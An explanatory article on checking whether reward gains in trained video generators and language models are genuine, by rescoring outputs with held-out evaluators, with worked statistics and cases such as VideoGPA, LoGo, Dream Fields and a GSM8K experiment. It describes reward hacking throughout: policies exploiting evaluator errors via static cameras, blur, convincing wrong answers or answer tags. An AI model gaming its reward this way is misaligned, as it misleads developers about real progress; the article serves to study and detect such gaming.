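# Testing whether a reward gain is real: scoring with evaluators the model was not trained on

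## Why a score stops being evidence once a model is trained on it

Developers train many AI models by scoring their outputs and adjusting the models to make high-scoring outputs more common. The score usually comes from a program or another model, because people are too slow and expensive to grade everything used in training. Training will almost certainly raise the score, whether or not the model's work gets better. Running the same scorer again is the quickest check, but developers need evidence from outside the training loop to know whether the work has improved.

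### A video generator and its reconstructor

Video generators tend to depict space inconsistently, so a cupboard changes shape or a wall drifts as the camera moves. Du, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *VideoGPA*, tried to reduce such faults in CogVideoX, a family of video generators. They took their score from VGGT, a neural network that uses a video's frames to estimate the camera's position and its distance to each visible point.

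The scoring works as follows. VGGT processes ten frames. Its estimates place every pixel in one common 3D space, which gives a cloud of coloured points. A program then draws that cloud from each of the ten camera positions and compares the drawings with the original frames. The mismatch is the reprojection error:

$$E = \frac{e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_{10}}{10}, \qquad e_k = m_k + p_k$$

Here $e_k$, the error of frame $k$, is the sum of $m_k$ and $p_k$. The first term, $m_k$, is the mean squared difference between the pixel values of the frame and its drawing. The second, $p_k$, is the LPIPS score, a neural network's estimate of how different the two pictures look. A video of an unchanging room gets a low error. If the cupboard changes shape halfway through, the cloud contains two cupboards in one place and the drawings no longer match the frames.

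For each starting image or caption, Du and colleagues generated three videos and paired the ones with the lowest and highest error. They dropped pairs whose errors differed by 0.05 or less, leaving about 2,500. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the generator to favour the lower-error video in each pair. On scenes kept out of training, the reprojection error fell from 0.687 to 0.638 for videos that start from an image.

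The model was trained to lower this score, so that fall of 0.049 confirms that the optimisation worked but leaves open whether the rooms became more solid. The breakdown doesn't help much. The paper also lists LPIPS separately, and subtraction shows that it accounts for 0.045 of the fall. Nearly the whole gain therefore depends on one neural network's comparison of frames with pictures drawn from another network's estimates.

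Besides the reprojection error, Du and colleagues reported a different geometric measure, the scores of a reward model that imitates human preferences, and a blind study in which 25 people chose among videos from four methods. These results are stronger evidence than the reprojection error because they come from evaluators the model was not trained on.

### The terms

The model in training is the **policy**, whether it writes text, makes video or describes the inside of another model. It starts as a **base model**, which has already learned from a very large body of data. In *Video Generation Models*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) use "post-training" for anything developers do after that stage to change a model's behaviour without training it from scratch. They also say that automatic scorers are common in video work because reliable human supervision of motion and continuity is scarce and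 expensive, though these learned evaluators may introduce biases of their own.

The **reward** is the number that training pushes up, and the **training evaluator** is the model or program that produces it. In VideoGPA, the training evaluator is the whole chain of VGGT, the drawing program and the comparison, and it influenced training indirectly, by choosing the pairs. A **held-out evaluator** is one whose score influenced neither the training nor the developers' choice of which checkpoint (saved version of the policy) to keep. The choice of checkpoint matters because picking the best of twenty by a score also optimises that score.

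Many evaluators are **judges**, which are language models or vision-language models that also accept pictures and video. A judge often uses a **rubric**, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, and marks each criterion as met or not met. *WorldAlign* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example with equal weights. Before training, a vision-language model writes a checklist of yes/no questions for each image and caption, covering whether the subject moves as intended, whether the motion is physically plausible, and whether the subject keeps its shape and texture. During training, a judge answers these questions for each generated video, and the reward is the fraction of yes answers.

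Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, points out that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job, since both take an output and estimate how good it is. They differ only in how they are used. He connects this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Researchers ran into this years ago when they trained text generators on BLEU and ROUGE, two metrics that count words shared with a reference text. The generators produced clumsy, non-fluent language that scored very well.

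**Reward hacking** occurs when a policy raises the training evaluator's score without the improvement that the score was meant to measure. Definitions vary in strictness. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) describes it as exploiting flaws or shortcuts in the reward to score highly in ways that conflict with the designer's goals. The paper also cites a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, who call a proxy reward "unhackable" relative to the true one if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. That definition only rules out harm, so it allows a policy's score to rise while its work stays equally good. We still count that as reward hacking here, because anyone who read the score as progress would be wrong.

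### How training finds an evaluator's mistakes

Several of the video projects use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the policy produces a group of outputs, and the training evaluator scores each one. GRPO converts each score $r$ into an advantage, $A = (r - \mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. It then adjusts the policy in small steps to make outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. *VGGRPO* (An, Kupyn and colleagues, 2026) trains video generators this way, with rewards for consistent reprojection and smooth camera motion.

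Only score differences within the group count, so an evaluator does harm when its errors favour one output over another, but not when it scores every output too high by the same amount. Dividing by $\sigma$ can make this harm worse. If all the outputs for a prompt are equally good, their scores differ only because of the evaluator's errors, and the division makes those errors as large as real differences in quality on other prompts.

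Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose an evaluator is right on average: its score equals the true quality plus an error that averages zero. Among the outputs for one prompt, let quality vary with a standard deviation of 6 points and the error with a standard deviation of 3, independently and both on a bell curve. Now take the best-scored of eight outputs. On average it scores about 9.5 points above the mean, of which about 7.6 points are quality and 1.9 are error. The error's share is

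$$\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2} = \frac{9}{36 + 9} = \frac{1}{5}$$

with $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$ the spreads of quality and error. An evaluator with no bias across all outputs overrates the ones it selects. If the outputs come to resemble each other in quality, so that $\sigma_q$ drops to 3, the share rises to a half.

Evaluators' mistakes correlate with recognisable features of the output, and a policy can learn to produce those features. If the mistakes were random, the policy could not learn to reproduce them, and the excess of 1.9 points would disappear as soon as it generated fresh outputs.

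A generator can lower reprojection error by hardly moving the camera, a well-known problem that He and colleagues note. Every frame is then nearly the same picture, and a point cloud can redraw it well whether or not the scene makes sense in three dimensions. They add a penalty whenever the estimated camera motion falls below a threshold. Du and colleagues instead removed static videos from both training and evaluation. Blur and dull colour can also lower the error, as Ma, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LoGo*, observed in their own generators.

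Reprojection error can still be a good measure for ordinary video. As long as few videos stand still, the weakness barely affects the average, and a researcher who compared the scores with human opinion could fairly call the evaluator accurate. Training then changes which videos the policy produces. Videos that the evaluator wrongly scores too high go from rare to common, so the earlier accuracy figure no longer applies. This biases the score after training upwards, even where most of the gain is genuine. Developers can add penalties only for the weaknesses they have noticed.

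### Two kinds of reconstructor

A **reconstructor** is a model that rebuilds something from the policy's output, so that the rebuilding error can serve as a score. VGGT, for example, rebuilds a 3D scene from video. An and colleagues describe such models as returning, for each frame, a camera pose, a depth map and a map of 3D points in a shared coordinate system. Newer ones also estimate how points move, which lets them separate moving objects from the static background.

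The other kind goes from text to an activation, which is a list of numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes a passage. The policy receives an activation and describes it in words. The reconstructor predicts the original numbers from the description alone, and the reward is higher the closer the prediction is. Natural language autoencoders work this way, with the reconstructor trained alongside the policy.

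A generated video has no true scene behind it, so VGGT supplies both the scene and the camera positions the program uses to check it, and a mistake in either can make the video's score too high. An activation, by contrast, exists before anyone describes it, so the reconstruction error is exact. But a human reader may not understand the description the way the reconstructor decodes it, because the policy and the reconstructor could converge on phrasings that encode the numbers well but give a person no true information.

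### New data, a new evaluator, a better evaluator

Testing on data that the model did not train on is a standard precaution against misleading results in machine learning. Du and colleagues trained on some portions of DL3DV-10K, a large collection of real scenes, and tested on another. They also changed the prompt style, from scripted camera commands in image-to-video training to natural descriptions in the test, and saw no sign that the generator had overfitted to the scripts. That conclusion is sound for prompts. However, a generator that had learned to make footage that VGGT redraws easily would make such footage of new scenes as readily as of familiar ones. Held-out data can expose a policy that memorised its training prompts, but it does not remove the circularity of scoring a model with the evaluator it was trained on.

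Shihab and colleagues faced the same problem in a study of automatic detectors for reward hacking. Human experts labelled 2,156 episodes, and the six detectors labelled another 13,091 by vote, counting an episode as hacking if at least three of them flagged it. Judging the detectors by their own labels would be circular, as the researchers acknowledged, and adding more such labels would not help. They reported accuracy only on the expert-labelled episodes.

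A held-out evaluator does address it, and the VideoGPA results already contain one. Du and colleagues trained a rival generator, Epipolar-DPO, on pairs chosen by epipolar error, which measures whether matching points in two frames fit the geometry of a single moving camera. Reprojection error chose none of the pairs VideoGPA is compared against here, so each generator can be looked at through the other's score:

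| Image-to-video generator | Reprojection error | Epipolar error |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.687 | 0.706 |
| Epipolar-DPO | 0.646 | 0.571 |
| VideoGPA | 0.638 | 0.564 |

VideoGPA's training pairs did not depend on epipolar error, yet it lowered that error slightly more than the generator trained on it did. This is better evidence than the 0.049 and makes it unlikely that the improvement was only a quirk of VGGT. It is not conclusive, because both measures are geometric, and Du et al. warn that frozen regions and collapsed textures can satisfy epipolar constraints. He et al. compare methods on both "reward-related" and "reward-independent" metrics.

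A **stronger evaluator** is one that is right more often, but even a very strong one becomes a training evaluator once its scores steer the training. Which evaluator is stronger can also depend on the task. Gehrmann compared CometKiwi, a small translation metric from 2022, with GPT-4o on hard pairs of translations that people had already ranked. CometKiwi picked the better translation 86% of the time from English into Chinese, against 80% for GPT-4o, but only 59% of the time from German into English, against 71%. For testing a reward gain (the rise in score from the model before training to the model after it), a mediocre evaluator that makes different mistakes from the training evaluator can be more useful than an excellent one that makes the same mistakes.

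Researchers check whether a gain is real in three ways. Rescoring the same outputs with a held-out evaluator rules out a gain that comes only from the training evaluator's mistakes. The two evaluators may both make the same mistake, so researchers also ask people to compare outputs without knowing which model produced them. If these people agree with the evaluators, that rules out a gain that only automated evaluators detect. Repeating the training with other base models and other rewards rules out a result that depends on one combination of model and reward. Proposed fixes for reward hacking especially need this last check, because a change to the reward, the data or the training may remove the one exploit its designers were looking at without preventing others.

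## What the difference between two evaluators measures

When researchers rescore a policy's outputs with a held-out evaluator, the gain rarely matches the one from the training evaluator. Suppose the training evaluator's score rises by 12 points and the held-out evaluator's by 3. A quarter of the improvement may be real, but that conclusion depends on assumptions that are easy to miss.

### Three parts of a score

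Let $T$ be the training evaluator's score for an output and $H$ the held-out evaluator's score for the same output:

$$T = q + s + p_T, \qquad H = q + s + p_H$$

Here $q$ is the output's true quality. The **shared error**, $s$, is whatever both evaluators get wrong in the same way. The private errors, $p_T$ and $p_H$, are each specific to one evaluator. If both evaluators overrate long answers by 2 points, those 2 points are part of $s$. If only the training evaluator overrates bullet points, that error is part of $p_T$.

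Averaging over many outputs and subtracting the averages before training from those after it gives the two gains:

$$\Delta T = \Delta q + \Delta s + \Delta p_T, \qquad \Delta H = \Delta q + \Delta s + \Delta p_H$$

Training can raise all three parts of $\Delta T$, because a point of error earns as much reward as a point of quality. The held-out evaluator's private error earns no reward, so nothing in training pushes it up. If it stays roughly constant, then

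$$\Delta T - \Delta H \approx \Delta p_T$$

The difference between the two gains therefore estimates how much private error the training added, which is 9 points in the example. Quality and shared error cancel out of the difference but remain in the held-out gain. The 3-point held-out gain could therefore be 3 points of better work, or 5 points of shared error combined with a 2-point loss of quality. Training tends to raise shared error because it is part of the reward, so it is safer to treat the held-out gain as an upper limit on the true improvement than as an estimate of it.

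The assumption about $p_H$ can fail too. If training makes answers longer and the held-out evaluator underrates long answers, $p_H$ falls and the difference overstates the training evaluator's private error.

*Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023) reports an experiment that measured private error almost in isolation. The researchers trained two preference models (reward models fitted to human choices) on separate sets of 10,000 examples. They used model A to pick the best of $n$ responses, then compared A's score for that response with B's. The models differed in little except their training examples, so a gap between their scores that widens with $n$ is mostly private error. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) reports the same test on two collections of human preferences, HH-RLHF and SHP. The gap appeared only at high $n$ on HH-RLHF, but on SHP it was already significant at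 about four responses, which is very little optimisation.

### The transferred share

The **transferred share** is the gain under the held-out evaluator divided by the gain under the training evaluator, with both measured on the same outputs and a comparable scale. In the example it is 3/12, or 25%.

Even a high transferred share can overstate how much of the gain is quality. In the earlier invented example of picking the best of eight outputs, quality had a variance of 36 and the evaluator's error a variance of 9. Suppose 5 of those 9 are shared error and 4 are private, and that quality and both errors are independent and normally distributed. The transferred share is then $(36+5)/45$, or 91%, but only $36/45$, or 80%, of the gain is quality.

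A low share can also have innocent explanations, most obviously a difference in scale between the evaluators. VideoGPA lowered reprojection error by 0.049 and epipolar error by 0.142, but that doesn't mean 290% of the gain transferred. Preference models have the same problem. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) warns that the absolute value of a preference model's score has no meaning, and it subtracts each model's mean score on a common dataset. This gives the models a common zero but not a common unit. The paper also found that larger test models gave more widely separated scores to the policies, so a small held-out model may give a lower share for the same outputs.

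A judge's mistakes can also shrink a real gain. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out the arithmetic for a judge that marks each answer correct or incorrect. Let $\theta$ be the true accuracy, $a$ the judge's sensitivity (the fraction of correct answers it accepts) and $b$ its specificity (the fraction of incorrect answers it rejects). The expected score is

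$$r = (a + b - 1)\,\theta + (1 - b)$$

With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.7$, a real rise in accuracy from 50% to 60% moves the expected score from 60% to 66%. If the training evaluator were perfect, the transferred share would be 60% even without hacking.

If $a$ and $b$ are known, solving for $\theta$ corrects the score:

$$\theta = \frac{r + b - 1}{a + b - 1}$$

Lee and colleagues estimate $a$ and $b$ from answers that people have also labelled, and they widen the confidence interval to allow for errors in those estimates. At the error rates above and a raw score of 30%, it takes about 200 labelled answers to get an interval narrower than 10 points.

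But $a$ and $b$ may differ between the two models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured $a + b - 1$ for two models answering biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. With Mistral Large as the judge, it was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. Correcting both models' scores with the same $a$ and $b$ can reverse the sign of the estimated difference, and Fiedler found a case where the corrected estimate was confidently negative although the true difference was positive.

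The two models being compared can also be one policy before and after training. Suppose the policy's accuracy stays at 50%, but it learns to write wrong answers that look right, so the judge's specificity drops from 0.7 to 0.6. The score rises from 60% to 65%. This reward hacking changes $b$, and correcting the new score with values measured before training would leave a false gain, so people need to label outputs from both versions of the policy.

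Random noise that averages zero does not change the expected gain, but on a small sample it can easily make a true gain of 12 look like a gain of 3.

### Calibrating with a known improvement

A researcher can account for differences in scale and sensitivity by testing both evaluators on an improvement known to be real. For example, they could plant errors in copies of correct solutions and record how far each evaluator's score drops. If the training evaluator's score drops by 8 points and the held-out evaluator's by 2, a real improvement should raise the held-out score by about a quarter as much as the training score. The gains of +12 on the training evaluator and +3 on the held-out one would then match what a real improvement would produce. If both scores drop by 8, differences in scale and sensitivity don't explain the 9-point gap between those gains. The known improvement should resemble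 the claimed one, because a judge may be sensitive to arithmetic errors but barely respond to clumsy prose.

In *Autorubric*, a paper on a rubric-grading toolkit, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) give numbers that allow a rough version of this. They had a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, write reviews of ten scientific papers under different instructions. Two judges graded the reviews on ten yes/no criteria. One set of instructions came from experts, and another came from a language model that revised a vague one-line instruction in response to Gemini-3-Flash's grades.

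| Instructions | Gemini-3-Flash | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One vague line | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Written by experts | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Revised using Gemini's grades | 0.85 | 0.74 |

The revision gained 0.38 under Gemini and 0.16 under GPT-5.4-mini, so 42% of the gain transferred. The experts' instructions, which were written without using Gemini's grades, gained 0.35 and 0.20, a transferred share of 57%. The revision's share is about three quarters of the experts'. This comparison only illustrates the method, because GPT-5.4-mini graded newly written reviews, ten papers is a small sample, and the case for calling the experts' improvement real depends on who wrote the instructions.

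### Reading the possible results

Once the scales are comparable, a rise in the training evaluator's score can come with several results:

| Result | Possible causes | Justified conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The held-out score rises about as much | Better work, shared error, or both | The gain is not private to the training evaluator |
| The held-out score stays flat | Private error, or a held-out evaluator too insensitive to register the gain | None until a known improvement has moved the held-out score |
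| The held-out score falls | Worse work, or a private error of the held-out evaluator | The reward gain is not evidence of progress, and people should look at the outputs |
| The evaluators rank several systems differently | Private error in either evaluator, or noise | No claim about which system is best |

In the review experiment, Gemini ranks the revised instructions above the experts' and GPT-5.4-mini ranks them below, though the confidence intervals overlap. Judges also disagree about systems that weren't trained on their scores. On ResearcherBench, a set of research questions, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had scored OpenAI's research agent slightly above Google's, 0.703 to 0.693. When Rao and Callison-Burch used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's agent led 0.692 to 0.620. Researchers should therefore measure how much two evaluators disagree before training, and attribute only the increase in disagreement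 to training.

### Where the method comes from

*Helpful and Harmless Assistant* distinguished a "train" preference model from a "test" one in April 2022. Later that year Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, turned the comparison into a controlled experiment. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of responses, used 90,000 of the pairs to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised policies against the smaller models while tracking the gold score.

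They optimised in two ways: reinforcement learning, and best-of-$n$ sampling, which keeps the highest-scored of $n$ responses. To measure how far this moved a policy, they used the KL divergence, which grows as the policy's distribution of outputs departs from the one it started with. With $d$ as the square root of that divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

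Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The gold score climbs at first, at a rate that depends on $\alpha$, then peaks and falls as the $\beta$ term grows. Meanwhile, the small model's own score keeps climbing. For best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and its height is $\alpha^2/4\beta$, so halving $\beta$ doubles the maximum gain. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested it successfully up to $n = 60{,}000$.

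A falling held-out score is a worse sign than a flat one. Gao and colleagues proved that if the small model's score were normally distributed quality plus independent normal noise, the gold score would rise in fixed proportion to it. Noise of that kind can reduce the share of a gain that carries over to the gold score, but it can't turn the gain into a loss. They attributed the fall in the gold score mainly to outputs unlike anything in the small models' training data, where those models' scores no longer tracked quality.

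The design also rules out shared error, because the gold model's scores count as true even where they are wrong. A real held-out evaluator may share errors with the reward model used in training. Gao and colleagues named correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not hold in practice.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later applied the reinforcement-learning curve to methods like DPO, which need no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's choices in place of the gold score. The curve fitted well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the fit gives little reason to prefer the original formula.

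Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one after repeating the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and small models of 0.6 to 4 billion. The best achievable gold gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. Data helps slowly: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. Developers who let $K$ grow much faster than $\log M$ risk optimising the reward model's errors. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train a policy, so the rule is still untested for training itself.

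### A probe that changed two things

Rao and Callison-Burch also changed the judge after training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small language model, using Gemini-3-Flash's rubric scores on 321 prompts as the reward. On 81 other prompts, the mean score given by Gemini-3-Flash rose from 0.756 to 0.795, a gain of 0.039 ($p = 0.032$). With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, the mean rose from 0.772 to 0.795, a gain of 0.023 ($p = 0.243$).

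The transferred share is 59%, but the other 41% isn't necessarily reward hacking. Rao and Callison-Burch had both versions of the model write new responses for GPT-5.4-mini to grade, and they acknowledge that the result can't separate the effect of changing the judge from the effect of changing the responses. The trained model's mean is 0.795 under both judges, so the whole difference comes from the untrained model, which scored 0.016 higher the second time. GPT-5.4-mini may be more lenient towards that model's answers, or the model may have written a better batch.

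Rao and Callison-Burch also chose the best of ten checkpoints by their scores on the same 81 prompts, so the chosen checkpoint's 0.795 under Gemini is probably due in part to luck. Its score on new responses would probably be lower, even with Gemini as the judge.

The sample is also too small to rule out either no gain or the full gain of 0.039. The reported effect size implies that the change per prompt under GPT-5.4-mini had a standard deviation of about 0.18, which gives a 95% interval for the gain of roughly −0.016 to 0.062. Detecting a gain of 0.023 with 80% power would take about 460 prompts.

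### Rescoring the same outputs in pairs

The remedy is to store the outputs and have both evaluators score the same ones. In the Autorubric experiment, this would have meant sending the 162 original responses to GPT-5.4-mini, which would have required about 1,200 yes/no judgments. Any difference between the gains would then come from the evaluators.

For each prompt $i$, let $t_i$ be the change in the training evaluator's score from the old output to the new one, and $h_i$ the change in the held-out evaluator's score, after any rescaling. With $g_i = t_i - h_i$, the estimate over $n$ prompts and its 95% interval are

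$$\bar g \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_g}{\sqrt n}$$

where $\sigma_g$ is the standard deviation of the $g_i$. Pairing matters because prompts differ greatly in difficulty, and much of that variation drops out when each prompt is compared with itself. In the example with gains of 12 and 3, suppose there are 200 prompts and $\sigma_g$ is 30. The difference is then 9 points, give or take 4.2. If the policy wrote several outputs per prompt, researchers should average them first, since outputs for one prompt are not independent evidence.

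The transferred share is a ratio, so its interval is easier to get by bootstrap. A program draws 200 prompts at random from the 200, allowing repeats, and recomputes both gains and their ratio. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the ratios form the interval. Fiedler resamples paired items in the same way to compare models. When the training gain is close to zero, the ratio is very unstable, so it is better to report only the two gains.

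These intervals account for the choice of prompts and some of the randomness in the outputs, but not for variation between training runs. The test should not include any prompts used to choose the checkpoint.

### When only the answer extractor changes

A held-out evaluator can be as simple as a different rule for finding the answer in a text. In a small exploratory study with a single random seed, a researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems. The prompt asked the model to put its final answer between tags. In one run, the reward counted an answer as correct only if the right number was between the tags.

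Under that rule, accuracy rose from 0.100 to 0.270. Under a rule that takes the last number in the text, it rose from about 0.265 to 0.282. The transferred share, which is the second gain divided by the first, is about 10%.

The last-number rule was more reliable than the tag rule on the untrained model's answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 read 500 of these answers and identified the final answer in each. Of the 140 that were correct, the tag rule had credited 44 and the last-number rule 128. The untrained model often solved the problem but left out the tags. Training raised its use of tags from 42% of answers to 89%, so the tag rule recognized a larger share of the correct answers, even though the model's arithmetic barely changed.

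Another run rewarded only the use of the tags. Tag use rose from 44% to 100%, and accuracy under the last-number rule fell from 0.228 to 0.025.

A third run, rewarded by the last-number rule, shows the largest apparent reversal, but it can't be attributed to the scoring because two things changed at once, as in the Autorubric probe. Accuracy under that rule rose from 0.265 to 0.325. When Claude Haiku 4.5 identified the answers in a final test of 50 problems, accuracy was 0.32, down from 0.46 before training. In that test the model also always took the most probable next word, whereas the earlier figures came from random sampling.

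## Video generators scored by a second 3D reconstructor

*Zero-Shot Text-Guided Object Generation with Dream Fields* (Jain, Mildenhall and colleagues, 2021) already optimised against one model and tested with another when generating 3D objects from captions. Its reward came from CLIP, a type of model that scores how well a picture matches a caption. It represented each object as a small neural network that gives the colour and density at every point in space. A program drew the object from a random direction, CLIP scored the drawing against the caption, and the program adjusted the network slightly to raise the score, repeating this about 10,000 times per object.

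Jain and colleagues tested the objects by rendering them from a camera height that the optimisation had not used and measuring how often a model matched a rendering to its own caption. They did this with three models, and used each in turn as the reward. Two were versions of CLIP trained on the same 400 million captioned images. The third, LiT, was trained on billions.

| Pictures | Matched by CLIP B/32 | Matched by CLIP B/16 | Matched by LiT |
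|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 77.1% | 79.1% | 75.2% |
| Objects optimised with CLIP B/32 | 86.6% | 74.2% | 42.8% |
| Objects optimised with CLIP B/16 | 59.8% | 93.5% | 35.6% |
| Objects optimised with LiT | 59.5% | 66.7% | 88.9% |

Each set of objects scored higher than real photographs under the model used as its reward, but lower under both of the other models. The objects were often blurry or misshapen, so it is hard to believe that they illustrated the captions better than the photographs did. Jain and colleagues took the high scores as a sign of overfitting, which showed up when they changed the scoring model but not when they changed the camera height.

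The held-out score also depends on which second model is used. Objects optimised with CLIP B/16 score 59.8% under the other CLIP model but only 35.6% under LiT, although those two evaluators score real photographs about equally. Shared training data may have given the CLIP models some of the same errors. The held-out scores were also a poor guide to appearance. Objects optimised with CLIP B/32 did best in every held-out comparison, but Jain and colleagues found them too smooth and simple, and thought those optimised with LiT had the most detail.

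### From frames to a geometry score

Geometry rewards for video put a reconstructor in CLIP's place. With VGGT's estimates of depth and camera, the position of each pixel in the common 3D space is

$$\mathbf{X} = R\,(d\,K^{-1}\mathbf{u}) + \mathbf{t}$$

Here $\mathbf{u} = (u, v, 1)$ holds the pixel's coordinates, $d$ is its depth, and the matrix $K$ describes the lens. The vector $K^{-1}\mathbf{u}$ gives the direction from the camera through the pixel, and multiplying it by $d$ gives the point's position relative to the camera. The camera's rotation $R$ and position $\mathbf{t}$ then move the point into the common space. To redraw a frame from the merged points, the program runs the same calculation backwards.

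The reconstructor's mistakes affect the score. Suppose a camera with a focal length of 500 pixels moves one metre sideways past a vase four metres away. The vase should shift by $500 \times 1/4 = 125$ pixels. If VGGT estimates the distance at five metres, the program calculates a shift of 100 pixels. A correct video is then marked as 25 pixels off, while a video that shifts the vase by 100 pixels gets a perfect score. If VGGT consistently misjudges certain scenes, a policy can learn to produce videos that match its mistakes. Another reconstructor that estimates four metres would expose the error.

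Researchers often report the match between the drawings and the frames as a **peak signal-to-noise ratio** (PSNR), in decibels. With pixel values between 0 and 1,

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{1}{\text{MSE}}$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the two pictures. Higher is better. A rise of 3 decibels halves the squared difference, and a rise of 10 divides it by ten.

**Epipolar error** needs no depth estimates. One pixel in one frame could show a point at any distance along its line of sight. From the second camera position, that line of sight appears as a line across the picture, and the same point must lie somewhere on it. For a matched pair of points $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{x}'$ this means

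$$\mathbf{x}'^{\top} F\, \mathbf{x} = 0$$

where the matrix $F$ describes the relation between the two cameras. A program can estimate $F$ from the matched points alone. The epipolar error is roughly the distance between a point and its line, so lower is better. The measure rests on classical geometry, though a learned model may still find the matching points. Its weakness is that a point can slide along its line for free. If the camera moves sideways, the lines are horizontal, so between two frames the measure catches a vase that rises but misses one that drifts to the side.

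### LoGo under two reconstructors

LoGo, by Ma and colleagues, trains video generators to keep a scene consistent over long camera movements. It addresses the problem that a single score for a whole video hides local faults. If one door changes shape while the rest of the building stays consistent, the video still scores well, so training does little to correct the door.

LoGo therefore scores small regions of space. VGGT processes selected frames, and a program divides the resulting point cloud into cubes called voxels. A 240-frame video typically gives about 3,000 voxels of 200 points each. The error of a voxel is the average, over all the pixels that fall into it, of

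$$\alpha\,\lVert \hat{c} - c \rVert^2 + (1 - \alpha)\,\lvert \hat{z} - z \rvert$$

where $c$ is the pixel's colour in the video and $z$ the depth that VGGT gives it, while $\hat{c}$ and $\hat{z}$ are the colour and depth that the merged point cloud predicts there. Ma and colleagues weighted colour and depth equally for two of their three base models. For the third, Lyra2, they lowered the weight on colour to 0.3 to reduce reward hacking.

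The reward for voxel $i$ combines this local error with the average error $e$ of the whole video:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4}\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\bar{e}_i - e_i}{Z_i}\right) + \frac{1}{4}\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\bar{e} - e}{Z}\right)$$

The bars mark averages, the $Z$ terms put the differences on a common scale, and "clip" keeps each fraction between −1 and 1. An average voxel in an average video gets 0.5, and the reward can range from 0 to 1. Each patch of the video then receives the mean reward of the voxels visible in it, so training can penalise the door without penalising the building.

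For the test, Ma and colleagues built TrajectoryBench, a set of 2,000 starting images with camera paths. The easy paths have one movement over 80 frames, and the hard ones have seven or eight over 240. They computed PSNR with VGGT and again with Depth Anything 3, another network that estimates depth and cameras. They also used a Gaussian reconstruction, which represents the scene as soft coloured blobs and draws the frames from them.

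When computing depth-based PSNR, they left the frame under test out of the point cloud. Otherwise the frame's own pixels would land back where they came from and match perfectly, however inconsistent the rest of the video was. These are the results for Lingbot2, a base model with 14 billion parameters:

| Measure | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR with VGGT | 16.9 | 19.0 | +2.1 |
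| PSNR with Depth Anything 3 | 16.0 | 18.2 | +2.2 |
| PSNR with Gaussian reconstruction | 16.9 | 18.4 | +1.5 |
| Epipolar error | 1.507 | 1.111 | −26% |

The transferred share from VGGT to Depth Anything 3 is 2.2/2.1, or 105%. Rounding alone could put it anywhere from about 95% to 115%, so the two gains are effectively equal. The standard error of each PSNR is about 0.05, so neither gain is likely to be due to chance. By the reasoning of the previous section, equal gains mean that training added little or no error specific to VGGT. The other two base models gained less, but their gains also matched under both reconstructors, at 1.2 decibels for UniWorld and 1.3 for Lyra2.

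The gain under the Gaussian measure is only 71% of the gain under VGGT, but the Gaussian measure may be less sensitive. The benchmark allows a rough calibration, because its easy videos, which are short with one camera movement, are easier to keep consistent than its hard ones, which are long with eight. The untrained Lingbot2 scores higher on the easy videos than on the hard ones by 7.3 decibels under VGGT, 6.1 under Depth Anything 3 and 5.3 under the Gaussian measure. At that ratio, a real improvement of 2.1 decibels under VGGT should add about 1.5 under the Gaussian measure, which matches the observed gain. The easy and hard videos differ in other ways too, so the close agreement is partly luck.

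Depth Anything 3 was not fully held out, because Ma and colleagues used it, among other measures, to compare five voxel sizes on TrajectoryBench before choosing one. The choice probably mattered little, since three of the sizes scored within 0.3 decibels of each other on the hard paths. Their camera-control results are weaker evidence. Camera rotation error fell from 13.2 to 8.9 degrees, but training rewarded low camera error, and VGGT estimated the camera's motion for the test.

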